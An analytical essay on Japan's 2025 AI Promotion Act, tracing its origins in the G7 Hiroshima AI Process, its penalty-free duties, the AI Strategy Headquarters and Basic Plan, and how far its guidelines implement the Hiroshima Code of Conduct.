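# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and the Hiroshima AI Process

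## The Hiroshima AI Process and the road to a Japanese law, 2023 to early 2025

Japan's AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is the country's first law written for artificial intelligence (AI), and it contains no penalties. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. According to the official English summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, the Act creates a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the Prime Minister, requires a national AI plan and expects businesses to cooperate with both.

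The Act also requires the state to set guidelines in line with international norms. Japanese officials chiefly have in mind the norms from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023 as chair of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Whether the Act carries out what the G7 agreed is disputed. Both the G7 texts and the guidelines are voluntary, and a company that ignores them faces no sanction under the Act.

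### What the G7 agreed in 2023

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) a political subject. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed a joint process to work out international rules for it. On 30 October the leaders issued a short statement, a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). In the statement, they called on developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the Code and told their ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year (G7, 2023). The digital ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, 2024), and the leaders approved it the same month. It added a second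 version of the Guiding Principles for "all AI actors", whereas the October texts address only organisations that develop advanced systems.

The Guiding Principles are eleven short points. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns them into eleven actions, with some detail under each. It is meant for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", whether companies, universities, public bodies or civil society groups. Both texts are soft law, which means they set expectations without legal penalties.

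Under the first and most specific action, developers should test their systems at several points before release, using both their own testers and outside ones. The tests should include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The G7 listed dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation, threats to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

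After release, developers should watch for misuse and incidents and keep records of them. The G7 suggests prizes or bounties for outsiders who find flaws. Developers should share what they learn about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers and, where appropriate, with public authorities. With each significant new release, they should publish a report on the system's limits, its evaluations and the results of red-teaming. They should store model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, in a secure environment, restrict access to them and guard against insider threats. They should also mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, "where technically feasible". The Code's other actions concern internal risk policies, safety research, AI for problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection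 of personal data and intellectual property.

The strength of the G7's wording varies from line to line. The text uses "should" for testing but the weaker "are encouraged to" for copyright safeguards, and "as appropriate" appears throughout. It sets no threshold of computing power for what counts as "advanced" and no deadline for reporting an incident.

Both sides of the later Japanese argument could cite the same page of the G7 text. Its statement that "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions" supports a government that wants to stay with guidelines. But the G7 also calls on developers to follow the Code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", which makes the Code look like a stopgap until firmer rules arrive.

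### Reports that nobody checks

The G7 governments had also promised in the Code to propose ways of monitoring it. They gave this task to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, under Italy's presidency in 2024. The OECD ran a pilot that year and opened the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (OECD) on 7 February 2025. It is a questionnaire based on the Code's eleven actions. Organisations describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, inform the public, govern themselves internally and authenticate content, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites organisations to submit a new report each year.

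The first deadline for reports was 15 April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or only deploy them. The OECD (2026) wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. More than 50 organisations pledged to submit a report.

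By 30 November 2026 the OECD's list of submissions held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from the previous two months. They came from about 44 organisations, 11 of them Japanese. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school had each reported twice. No Chinese developer was on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and France's Mistral AI had pledged in May to use the new version, but six months later none of them had a report under it.

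These reports are weak evidence of what developers actually do, because the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. It also states that being listed certifies nothing. Participation is voluntary, and a developer that never reports is only left off the list. The framework is far from supervision, but it has some value because outsiders can compare a company's published account with another company's, or with its own later conduct.

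Japan has worked to widen support for the process beyond the G7. In Paris in May 2024, Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that endorse the spirit of the process but take on no duty to legislate. It started with 49 member countries and regions, Newsday reported. By March 2026 it had 66, along with 38 partner organisations, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026).

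### Guidelines first

At home, Japan began with guidelines. In April 2024 the communications ministry and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three older sets of guidance. The latest version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) describes the guidelines as a "living document" that supports voluntary efforts. Ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, apply to every business that develops, provides or uses AI. How much a business should do depends on the size of the risk and its resources.

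Japan's domestic guidance applies the Hiroshima texts at two levels. Any business involved with AI should follow the Guiding Principles for all AI actors. Developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the Guiding Principles and the Code written for them, and the ministries refer these developers to the OECD's reporting framework. Japan had included the Hiroshima commitments in this guidance by the spring of 2024, a year before it had any AI law.

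Japan also founded an AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024, the third in the world after those of Britain and the United States. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and works on methods for evaluating AI safety, but it cannot compel developers to do anything.

### A draft with penalties

That same month, a group of lawyers and a law professor proposed a much tougher approach. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), by Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and colleagues, sketched a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI" that would apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The group belonged to a working group of the AI project team in the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, but wrote in a private capacity.

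They argued that voluntary cooperation works in quiet times but fails when a government most needs it, and they gave two scenarios. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, an American model causes serious trouble. The developer deals first with the American and European authorities, because the law there requires it to, and the Japanese government learns the details late.

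The remedy had several steps. The state would designate developers above a certain scale. Those developers would take on seven duties:

- internal and external safety testing in high-risk areas
- sharing information on risks with government and other companies
- protecting unreleased model weights
- letting third parties find and report flaws
- telling users when content is AI-generated
- publishing capabilities and limits
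- research on risks to society

Tonomura and colleagues took the list from the voluntary commitments that American companies had given the White House in 2023, but every item has a counterpart in the Hiroshima Code. Industry would write the detailed standards, an arrangement known as co-regulation. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body such as AISI, and the state could demand further information, inspect premises, and impose fines and criminal penalties. Tonomura and colleagues left the hardest questions open, including how to measure scale and how large the fines should be.

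The LDP project team's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (AI White Paper 2024), dated 11 April, observed that the Hiroshima process leaves each country to choose between law and self-regulation, and that Japan had chosen guidelines. It favoured keeping guidelines as the basis, but called on the government to create a minimal legal framework for AI models with extremely large risks, drawing on the February draft.

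Officials were more tentative. In May the government's AI Strategy Team, in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a paper on approaches to AI regulation, noted that Japan had no binding rules for large or high-risk AI like those appearing in Europe and America. The team considered a law for developers of such systems that would build on the Hiroshima texts, set out basic duties, and leave the details to AISI and industry. It weighed this against compliance costs, the risk that firms would become timid, and the difficulty of enforcing the law against a developer abroad that refuses to comply, but did not reach a decision.

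### The study group's answer

The government then set up an AI Institutional Study Group under its existing council of AI experts. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The group met seven times between August 2024 and February 2025 and heard from 15 companies, scholars and public bodies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Tonomura and a second member had earlier helped write the tougher February draft.

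A draft report appeared in late December and drew 4,557 public comments, by the secretariat's count (*「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果*, 2025), most of them from individuals. The final version, *中間とりまとめ* (Interim Report, 2025), came out on 4 February 2025. It recommended a statutory headquarters, a national strategy, government guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, and a legal basis for asking businesses, including foreign ones, for information. It did not propose inspections, fines or the designation of frontier developers.

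Two kinds of survey figures supported the case for a law. Some showed that the Japanese used AI little, others that they distrusted it. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, set them beside figures from other countries:

| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using it at work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
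| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $700 million in Japan, compared with about $67 billion in the United States. Officials reasoned that people who feel safe will use AI more, so rules and promotion go together. The table only weakly supports this, since Germans trust their rules more than Americans do but use generative AI less. The 9% figure was also soon out of date. By July 2025 the communications ministry put the share of people who had ever used generative AI at 26.7%, SoraNews24 reported in *Japanese government urging citizens to use generative AI more* (2025). If 77% of the public want regulation, that supports binding rules at least as well as it supports a law without penalties.

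The study group favored a light law for other reasons. It granted that penalties make rules easier to enforce. But legislators must define exactly what they punish, which takes time in a field that changes quickly, and a badly written rule can hold back an industry. Guidelines are quicker to revise, though they depend on goodwill. The group therefore wanted legal restrictions only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. It added that a law can influence businesses' conduct just by naming their responsibilities, even without penalties, a claim on which much of the case for the Act depends.

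Existing law was another reason. The group listed 14 risks, from deepfakes and leaked secrets to faulty self-driving cars, and named statutes already relevant to all but one. The exception was the possibility that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things a person can.

Another argument was about national character. Ichikawa, in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), links Japan's preference for soft law to its culture and social background. The study group argued more specifically that Japanese companies have a reputation for taking compliance very seriously, so a new regulation might make them hold back from research and products that the law would allow. The group cited no study for this. The argument also fits the February 2024 draft rather poorly, because duties on frontier developers would probably have fallen mostly on foreign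 companies, which the group noted supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

Attitudes to AI regulation had also changed abroad. Habuka's *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (2025) recalls that at the start of 2024 new regulation had seemed imminent in all the major developed economies. On 20 January 2025 the United States revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The study group mentioned the revocation but did not give it as a reason. It had published its draft almost a month earlier, so the revocation cannot have turned Japan towards a light law. The American election in November 2024 may have influenced some members, but there is no evidence of this in the report.

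The politicians presented the outcome as a continuation of earlier policy. Masaki Taira, who had led the LDP project team when it received the tougher draft, was digital minister by February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he repeated the party's old slogan at the meeting that adopted the report, saying that Japan would become the most AI-friendly country in the world, with minimum risks and maximum benefits. The study group did not permanently rule out stricter rules. *Overviews of Interim Report* (AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group), the official English summary, includes a note that provides for further review of the legal system as new risks emerge. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, 24 days after the report, and sent it to the Diet.

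## What the Act says and the headquarters it created, May to December 2025

The bill spent three months in the Diet before the House of Councillors, the upper house, passed it by majority vote on 28 May 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, but the chapters on the national plan and the headquarters took effect on 1 September, which the Cabinet Office gives as the date the Act came fully into force.

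White & Case's law firm commentary *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* classes the Act as a "fundamental law", which in Japan is a statute that sets basic policy for a field and leaves detailed rules to other laws. In a January 2025 memorandum for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, the Cabinet Office explained why AI needed one. Japan already had basic laws on science and on digital society, but neither covered the whole path from basic research to everyday use or had provisions on national security. The drafters modelled the Act on a 2014 law on health and medical strategy, which partly explains why the Act is so light. Most of its articles direct the state to make plans and coordinate ministries.

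### Which AI, and which dangers

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the official English version, defines AI technology broadly. Article 2 covers technology that substitutes for the human intellectual abilities of "cognition, inference and judgement" by artificial means, and the information systems that use it. The Cabinet Office mainly had general-purpose AI in mind. Its examples included machine learning and language processing, as well as chips that speed up training, methods for cleaning data, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

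The definition has no computing-power threshold or risk categories, so the same articles cover a shop's chatbot and the most capable model in the world. This does little harm while the Act has no penalties, because nobody needs to know exactly what the definition covers, but such a broad definition would be a poor basis for fines.

Under the principles in Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself and make its AI industry more competitive, for the sake of the economy and national security. Policy should cover every stage from basic research to daily use. Japan should also "endeavor to play a leading role" in international cooperation. The January draft would have committed Japan to playing that role.

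The dangers appear in Article 3(4). People who develop or use AI for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods may facilitate crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens' daily lives and rights. The article therefore calls for transparency in how people develop and use AI, along with other necessary measures, but puts no duty on any particular developer. The Cabinet Office's memorandum illustrated it with four cases:

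- a developer trains a model on data about computer viruses so that people without expertise can produce malware
- a developer knowingly leaves a pirate site in the training data and takes no steps to stop the model from producing near copies of existing works
- a fraudster uses AI to imitate another person's voice
- an employee types customers' details or trade secrets into an AI service without knowing who will receive them

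None of these is as serious as the gravest dangers on the G7's list, such as help with biological weapons or models that copy themselves, though the article's catch-all wording could cover those too.

Officials also cited a 2024 poll as evidence that worry was holding back the use of AI. About 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry. But people who already like the idea of AI are more likely to try it, so the poll cannot show that reassuring people would lead more of them to use it.

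### Who owes what

The Act gives duties to five groups, and the strength of the verb varies. The bilingual edition of the Act makes it possible to compare the Japanese and English wording:

| Who | What they owe | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| National government (Article 4) | Make and carry out AI policy | "is responsible for" (責務を有する) |
| Local governments (Article 5) | Make and carry out policies suited to their area | "is responsible for" (責務を有する) |
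| Universities and other research institutes (Article 6) | Do research, spread the results, train people, cooperate with government measures | "endeavor" (努める) |
| Businesses (Article 7) | Use AI to become more efficient and create new industries | "endeavor" (努める) |
| Businesses (Article 7) | Cooperate with national and local government measures | "must" (しなければならない) |
| Citizens (Article 8) | Learn about AI and cooperate with government measures | "endeavor" (努める) |

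"Businesses" here means anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, anyone who uses AI in their own business, and anyone who intends to do either.

Article 7 obliges businesses to cooperate, though commentators disagree about this duty. In the Japanese text, the verb for effort applies only to efficiency and new industries, while cooperation takes the ordinary verb ending for a legal obligation. The text therefore does not support the reading in FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from a privacy think tank, which describes a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", of the non-binding kind common in Japanese legislation. The drafters chose the wording deliberately, and the Cabinet Office explained that it had made the duty explicit because businesses connect research with society. The same bill uses the softer verb for universities and citizens.

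White & Case, by contrast, overstates the duty when it writes that businesses must "comply with" any policies the government creates under the Act. The Act requires them only to cooperate, which is a weaker duty, and it does not define cooperation. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law, but the Act sets no penalty and gives officials no power to order a company to do anything. FPF is therefore wrong about the wording but close to right about the practical effect. The "must" probably makes a refusal more awkward, because an official who asks for help can point to a statute.

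### Guidance without orders

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. The state collects information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. It then analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use has infringed citizens' rights, and considers how to respond. Based on the results, it gives guidance, advice or information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

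Under this article, the state analyzes cases after harm has occurred. The article also covers general research, so the state can study a model before anything goes wrong, but it has no right to see training data, test results or internal documents. It cannot enter premises, suspend a service, order a recall or impose a fine. The February 2024 draft contained some of these powers.

Many commentators expect the government to make up for this by "naming and shaming". FPF cites Japanese news reports that officials could probably publish companies' names in serious cases. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a note by the lawyer Akira Komatsu, states that the government may disclose the name of a business that violates its obligations. Article 16 does not explicitly grant this power, and it does not tie guidance to a violation.

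The official papers offer little support for naming companies either. The Cabinet Office's English overview lists "guidance, advice and announcement", which might suggest publicity, but the Japanese overview has "provision of information" in the same place. The January memorandum mentions public warnings about cases that may infringe people's rights, but not naming companies. The government could perhaps name a company in such a warning, or rely on the words "other necessary measures". The article can therefore plausibly be read to allow naming, but the Act sets no procedure for it, provides no test of when it is fair and gives the company no right to reply.

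The Act has no article on territorial scope. According to Chambers, discussions in the Diet indicated that it would apply to foreign companies, and White & Case notes that its definition of businesses does not distinguish between domestic and overseas ones. In practice, a developer in California has the same unenforceable duty to cooperate as one in Tokyo.

Other laws still carry penalties. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws, and using a cloned voice to commit fraud remains a crime. At the headquarters' first meeting, Manabu Sakai, chairman of the National Public Safety Commission, reported that people had misused AI to write ransomware and that the police were dealing with such cases under existing law.

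The European Union and South Korea went further, according to FPF. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts strict duties on others and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. South Korea's law lets a ministry investigate companies and order corrections, but its largest fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), so the orders matter more to a big developer than the fines do.

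### What the Diet asked for

The committees that handled the bill noticed some of these gaps and attached requests to it in supplementary resolutions. The Cabinet Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house, made 15 requests on 24 April, and its counterpart in the House of Councillors made 20 on 27 May, the day before the bill passed. Such resolutions have no legal force, but they record what legislators expect the government to do.

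The committees asked officials to protect trade secrets during inquiries into companies and not to demand too much work or disclosure. But they also asked the government to study effective measures for businesses that ignore its guidance, and to act on the findings. The lower house committee limited this request to matters that could pose serious risks. The upper house committee dropped that limit and added foreign companies. It also wanted officials to share information with businesses in normal times to help detect accidents early. Neither committee mentioned fines, but both evidently doubted that guidance would always be enough.

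The committees wanted the government to consider regulation, as strict as the degree of risk warranted, if a new risk emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. They also asked for research on AI alignment, making AI act in line with human values and purposes, and for better action against sexual deepfakes, especially those of children. They wanted companies that report under the Hiroshima reporting framework to be able to reuse those reports for duties under Japanese law. The upper house added requests on job losses and on the effects of data centres on their neighbours.

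The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working, in light of international trends in AI policy and other social and economic changes, and to take further measures if it finds them necessary. The review clause sets no deadline. In January the Cabinet Office had described a narrower clause, which would apply once a hidden risk had come to light or seemed likely to. The final wording also allows the government to revisit the law for other reasons, such as changes in other countries' laws.

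Under Article 10, the state is to take the legislative and financial measures its AI policy requires. White & Case also sees this as a possible route to stricter law, but that probably reads too much into the article. The Cabinet Office described it as the same clause that many other laws contain, and the Diet could pass a stricter law without it.

### The AI Strategy Headquarters

Articles 19 to 28 of the Act establish the AI Strategy Headquarters within the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy as deputies. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes the plan's implementation, and plans and coordinates other important AI policies. The Act does not give it the power to supervise companies.

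The Cabinet Office runs the secretariat. In a January memorandum, it assigned the work to the bureau for science, technology and innovation, on the grounds that AI policy is a permanent and specialised subject closely tied to the promotion of science. The same bureau had written the memorandum and the draft bill. Japan gave responsibility for AI policy, including its response to risks, to an office that mainly promotes research, and created no separate regulator.

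Under Article 25, the headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. If it finds this "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else for cooperation, including private companies. For these wider requests, the Japanese text uses a politer verb, 依頼する, which is closer to asking a favour. Officials had hearings with outside experts in mind, but the headquarters could also use this provision to ask an AI developer about a model. The developer could decline without any sanction.

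The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025, for 20 minutes. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba ordered work on the Basic Plan under four headings: using AI, creating it, making it more reliable and working alongside it. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for AI strategy, promised to revise the plan at least once a year. Most ministers described their own ministries' projects. Seiichiro Murakami, the communications minister, also brought up military uses of AI abroad and the possibility of humans losing control of it.

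The headquarters set up two bodies to do the detailed work. The AI Strategy Promotion Council, under the minister for AI strategy, brings together senior officials from agencies including the police, the competition authority and the Imperial Household Agency. The other is the panel of outside experts that both Diet committees had asked for.

Yutaka Matsuo, who had led the study group, chaired the expert panel's first meeting on 19 September. Seven of the 16 members present came from companies, including Sony, NEC and the Japanese AI developer Sakana AI. Five were academics and two were lawyers. The other two were Akiko Murakami, the director of AISI, and Yuko Harayama, who heads a centre that supports international AI experts. One of the lawyers, Atsushi Okada, had co-written the February 2024 draft with penalties, so the government had at least one adviser who had argued for binding duties.

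Most of the substantive discussion seems to have happened below the headquarters level. The expert panel met for two hours on 4 November and again on 5 December. On 19 December the headquarters took only ten minutes to approve the draft Basic Plan and the Article 13 guidelines, both without changes. By then Sanae Takaichi had succeeded Ishiba as Prime Minister, and Kimi Onoda had taken over AI strategy.

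### The first AI Basic Plan

The cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025. The aim stated in its subtitle is "Japan's revival" through "trustworthy AI". According to White & Case's summary, the plan responds to the same lag in AI investment and use that prompted the Act. It proposes building on the country's reputation for reliability and using AI to address labour shortages, weak investment and stagnant wages.

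The plan has four policies, which broadly follow Ishiba's headings: faster adoption, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change in society. Under the first, the government plans to set an example by using AI in its own offices. It also plans to link data from medicine, education and construction, and to review existing laws, including the personal information law. In many of the measures, the state supports or encourages others, and the plan adds no duties for developers.

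The money shows the priorities more clearly. White & Case breaks down the government's draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which came to 502.7 billion yen:

| Policy | Billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening AI development | 455.9 | 91% |
| Speeding up the use of AI | 43.8 | 9% |
| Changing society for AI | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| AI governance | 1.1 | 0.2% |

One project, a foundation model for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, accounts for 387.3 billion yen. The state planned to spend about 400 times as much on developing AI as on governing it. Spending is a crude measure of how seriously a government takes safety, though, since guidelines cost far less than computing power.

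Takaichi also told the December meeting that a recent economic package contained more than 400 billion yen for AI, and that the government would invest over 1 trillion yen "for the time being". From May 2026, more than 100,000 officials were to have access to Gennai, the government's own AI service. She wanted Japan to host an international AI summit as early as possible. She also told ministers to enlarge AISI to match its British counterpart, with a target of 200 staff. That would give Japan far more people able to test advanced models, though AISI would still need developers' consent to examine them.

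The government again preferred a voluntary text to address copyright infringement, one of the dangers listed in Article 3(4). On 26 December its intellectual property secretariat released a draft code for generative AI businesses. Under the draft, as White & Case describes it, a company would publish an outline of its training data and its policy on protecting rights, or explain why it had not. Rights holders with a possible legal claim could ask whether the company had used particular web pages. The draft cites the intent of the Act and, like the Act, imposes no fines.

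## How the Act was measured against the Hiroshima commitments, 2025 to mid-2026

Three articles of the Act connect it to international rules on AI, though it does not name the Hiroshima AI Process. Article 13 requires the state to set guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms", in Japanese Law Translation's wording. Article 17 requires the state to cooperate internationally and help write such norms, and Article 3(5) sets the aim that Japan play a leading role.

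### Which norms the Act means

The government almost certainly counts the Hiroshima texts among these norms. The Cabinet Office's January 2025 memorandum on the bill gives the Guiding Principles for all AI actors and the Code of Conduct as existing examples, and adds that the term would also cover norms that Japan helps to write later. It cites Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process to justify the principle of international cooperation in Article 3(5).

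A paper for the headquarters' first meeting, in September 2025, proposed to base the guidelines on the Hiroshima documents and the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. An annex listed the twelve Hiroshima principles for all AI actors, which are the eleven for developers plus one on responsible use. These papers show what officials intended, but a later government could give more weight to other norms without changing the Act.

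In the January memorandum, officials also made the legal case for soft law. They argued that existing international norms do not necessarily expect countries to compel their citizens to do anything, so a government can respond with non-binding guidelines. The Code supports this argument because it leaves the method to each country.

Yet the same officials set themselves a higher standard. They read the "purport" (趣旨) of a norm as including the aims and reasons behind it as well as its main content, and they wanted Japan to lead the world in implementing international norms by quickly reflecting them in domestic ones. A government can do that by publishing guidelines, but guidelines serve the Code's aim of spreading safe and trustworthy AI only if developers act on them.

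### What the guidelines ask of developers

The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. The provisional English version, *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), is about ten pages long and addresses everyone with a role under the Act, from ministries to citizens. The headquarters listed ten elements to consider, including safety, transparency, fair competition and innovation, but chose not to define "appropriateness". It left each organisation to decide what to do based on its size, its position and the risks of its AI.

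Businesses that develop or provide AI, including foreign ones, should pay particular attention to five matters:

- running a system of internal governance that identifies, assesses and deals with risks over the whole life of an AI system
- explaining, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and telling users about the system's limits and prohibited uses
- assessing the risk that criminals will misuse the AI, reducing false or biased outputs, preventing unintended operation, and developing tools such as watermarks
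- planning in advance how to keep services going after a system failure
- keeping in contact with the owners of data and creative works

The guidelines mention the Hiroshima process mainly in footnotes. In the introduction, the headquarters presents Japan's leadership of the process as a reason its framework could become an international model. Later it asks businesses to use international norms, and gives the Code and the Guiding Principles for all AI actors as examples in a footnote. In another footnote, it suggests the OECD's reporting framework as one way to manage risks, alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The headquarters expects companies that disclose such efforts to become more valuable and competitive.

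These references matter because the guidelines cover the most serious risks less fully than the Code does. The G7 put testing first in the Code, while the headquarters calls a mix of internal tests, independent external tests and red-teaming "desirable" in a footnote. The guidelines do not mention biological or chemical weapons, protecting model weights, or reporting incidents to other developers. In other areas they ask for more than the Code. On copyright, for example, the Code only encourages safeguards, whereas the guidelines ask businesses whose AI has a significant social impact to consider ways of returning benefits to rights holders.

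The guidelines are short partly because the government meant people to read them alongside the ministries' more detailed guidance. The September paper described this plan for a general text and listed 15 examples of the detailed guidance, in fields including schools, farming and industrial plants. The most important of these for developers are the AI Guidelines for Business, which refer makers of the most advanced systems to the Code. The marked-up text of version 1.2 shows that when the ministries revised these guidelines in March 2026, they added Hiroshima to a heading that had previously mentioned only businesses involved with advanced AI systems.

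A developer that follows the references from the Act will therefore arrive at the Code, but nothing obliges it to follow them.

### One incident, several texts

Whether the Act is compatible with the voluntary Hiroshima texts is a separate question from whether it makes anyone follow them, though commentators often merge the two. To see the difference, suppose a developer releases a model and learns three months later that criminals used it to write software that shut down several hospitals and harmed patients.

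Under the Hiroshima texts, developers should look for weaknesses and patterns of misuse after release and reduce them. They should also "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. The Guiding Principles for all AI actors repeat both points. The table compares the Code with the Japanese texts.

| Step | Code of Conduct | Article 13 guidelines | Articles 7 and 16 of the Act |
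|---|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the weakness | Developer should do this | Developer should assess and address criminal misuse | No duty on the developer |
| Report the incident to a government | Developer should work towards this | Only through the footnote citing the Code | No duty on the developer |
| Warn other developers | Developer should work towards this | Only through the footnote citing the Code | No duty on the developer |
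| Inform users | Developer should publish the system's limits | Developer should explain limits and prohibited uses | No duty on the developer |
| Answer officials' questions | Only the general call to share information | No specific request | Developer must cooperate with government measures, without a penalty for refusing |

Article 13 itself does not appear in the last column because it binds only the state, which met its duty by adopting the guidelines.

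The attack on the hospitals would surely count as a case for officials to analyse under Article 16. But the developer is not required to tell them about it, so they would have to learn of the model's role from the police, the hospitals or the press. They could then study the case, warn the public and advise the developer. The January memorandum also raised the possibility that they would review existing rules after such a study.

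The developer's duty to cooperate under Article 7 would matter only once the government took a measure that called for the developer's help. A developer that refused might receive guidance or recommendations, according to the law firm overview Oh-Ebashi (2025), and these would also be requests.

The Act is clearly compatible with the Hiroshima texts. It does not stop the developer from taking any step in the Code, the guidelines refer to the Code by name, and the G7 left each country free to choose its own method. Compatibility is a low standard, though, because a country without any AI law could also meet it. The Act's substantive addition in this case is the state's duty to study what happened. The Code addresses only the organisations that develop AI and gives governments no such duty.

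The Act does not require developers to follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. A developer that fixed a weakness without telling anyone would fall short of the Code's provision on incidents but would not break the Act. OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), an entry in a policy database, classes the Act as "binding" but notes that it sets no detailed compliance obligations or penalties. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Act places many duties on the government but very few on companies.

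Some lawyers see indirect pressure on companies to follow the guidelines. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) points out that Article 16 allows "other necessary measures" without defining them, which gives a cautious company a reason to comply. The firm also expects that, after an AI incident, compliance would count in directors' favour in any assessment of whether they fulfilled their duties to the company. This could give soft law some force through private disputes, but the firm cites no case in which it has happened, and the threat probably matters most to companies whose directors answer to Japanese courts.

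One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本のAI法制* (2026), a newsletter for companies, warns them not to conclude that they can do nothing because the law has no penalties. By its count, Article 7 is in substance the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies, and the two sets of guidelines cover what the law leaves out. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to know what officials and customers will expect of it, but it does not show what happens to a company that ignores those expectations.

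### A consistent approach that others can join

Hiroki Habuka, a research professor of law at Kyoto University, used to work on digital governance at Japan's economy ministry, according to *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an event transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In the October 2025 CSIS report *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka calls Japan's position "consistent and stable" while AI policy elsewhere changes rapidly. Japan relies on existing laws, supports AI users as much as it can and involves many parties in adjusting its policies. The Act gave this approach concrete form. The report's subtitle recommends "pluralistic interoperability", roughly the idea that countries can keep different systems as long as these work together.

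Dogan Kosterit (2025) writes in *AI Policy Corner* that the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, then changed course when major countries began to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. Neither this account nor Habuka's fully fits the events of 2024. Habuka is right that Japan never abandoned soft law, but it came closer to doing so than "stable" suggests, because both the ruling party and the government were discussing binding rules.

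Other observers link the Act more directly to Japan's diplomacy. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) treats the Act and the Hiroshima process together, as signs of a commitment to promote innovation, reduce risks and align with international discussions. Ichikawa likewise pairs Japan's soft law with its emphasis on making AI systems interoperable across borders. The Cabinet Office went further in slides of December 2025, presenting the Act as a model for the world that follows international guidelines while promoting innovation and dealing with risks.

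There is a good diplomatic argument for Japan's voluntary approach. Japan wants support for the Hiroshima process from governments with very different legal systems. Few of them would probably have joined its Friends Group if membership had meant copying the EU's AI Act. Japan also looks more sincere in asking others to accept voluntary standards if it relies on them at home. The drawback is that membership requires almost nothing of a government, so the size of the group is weak evidence of how developers behave.

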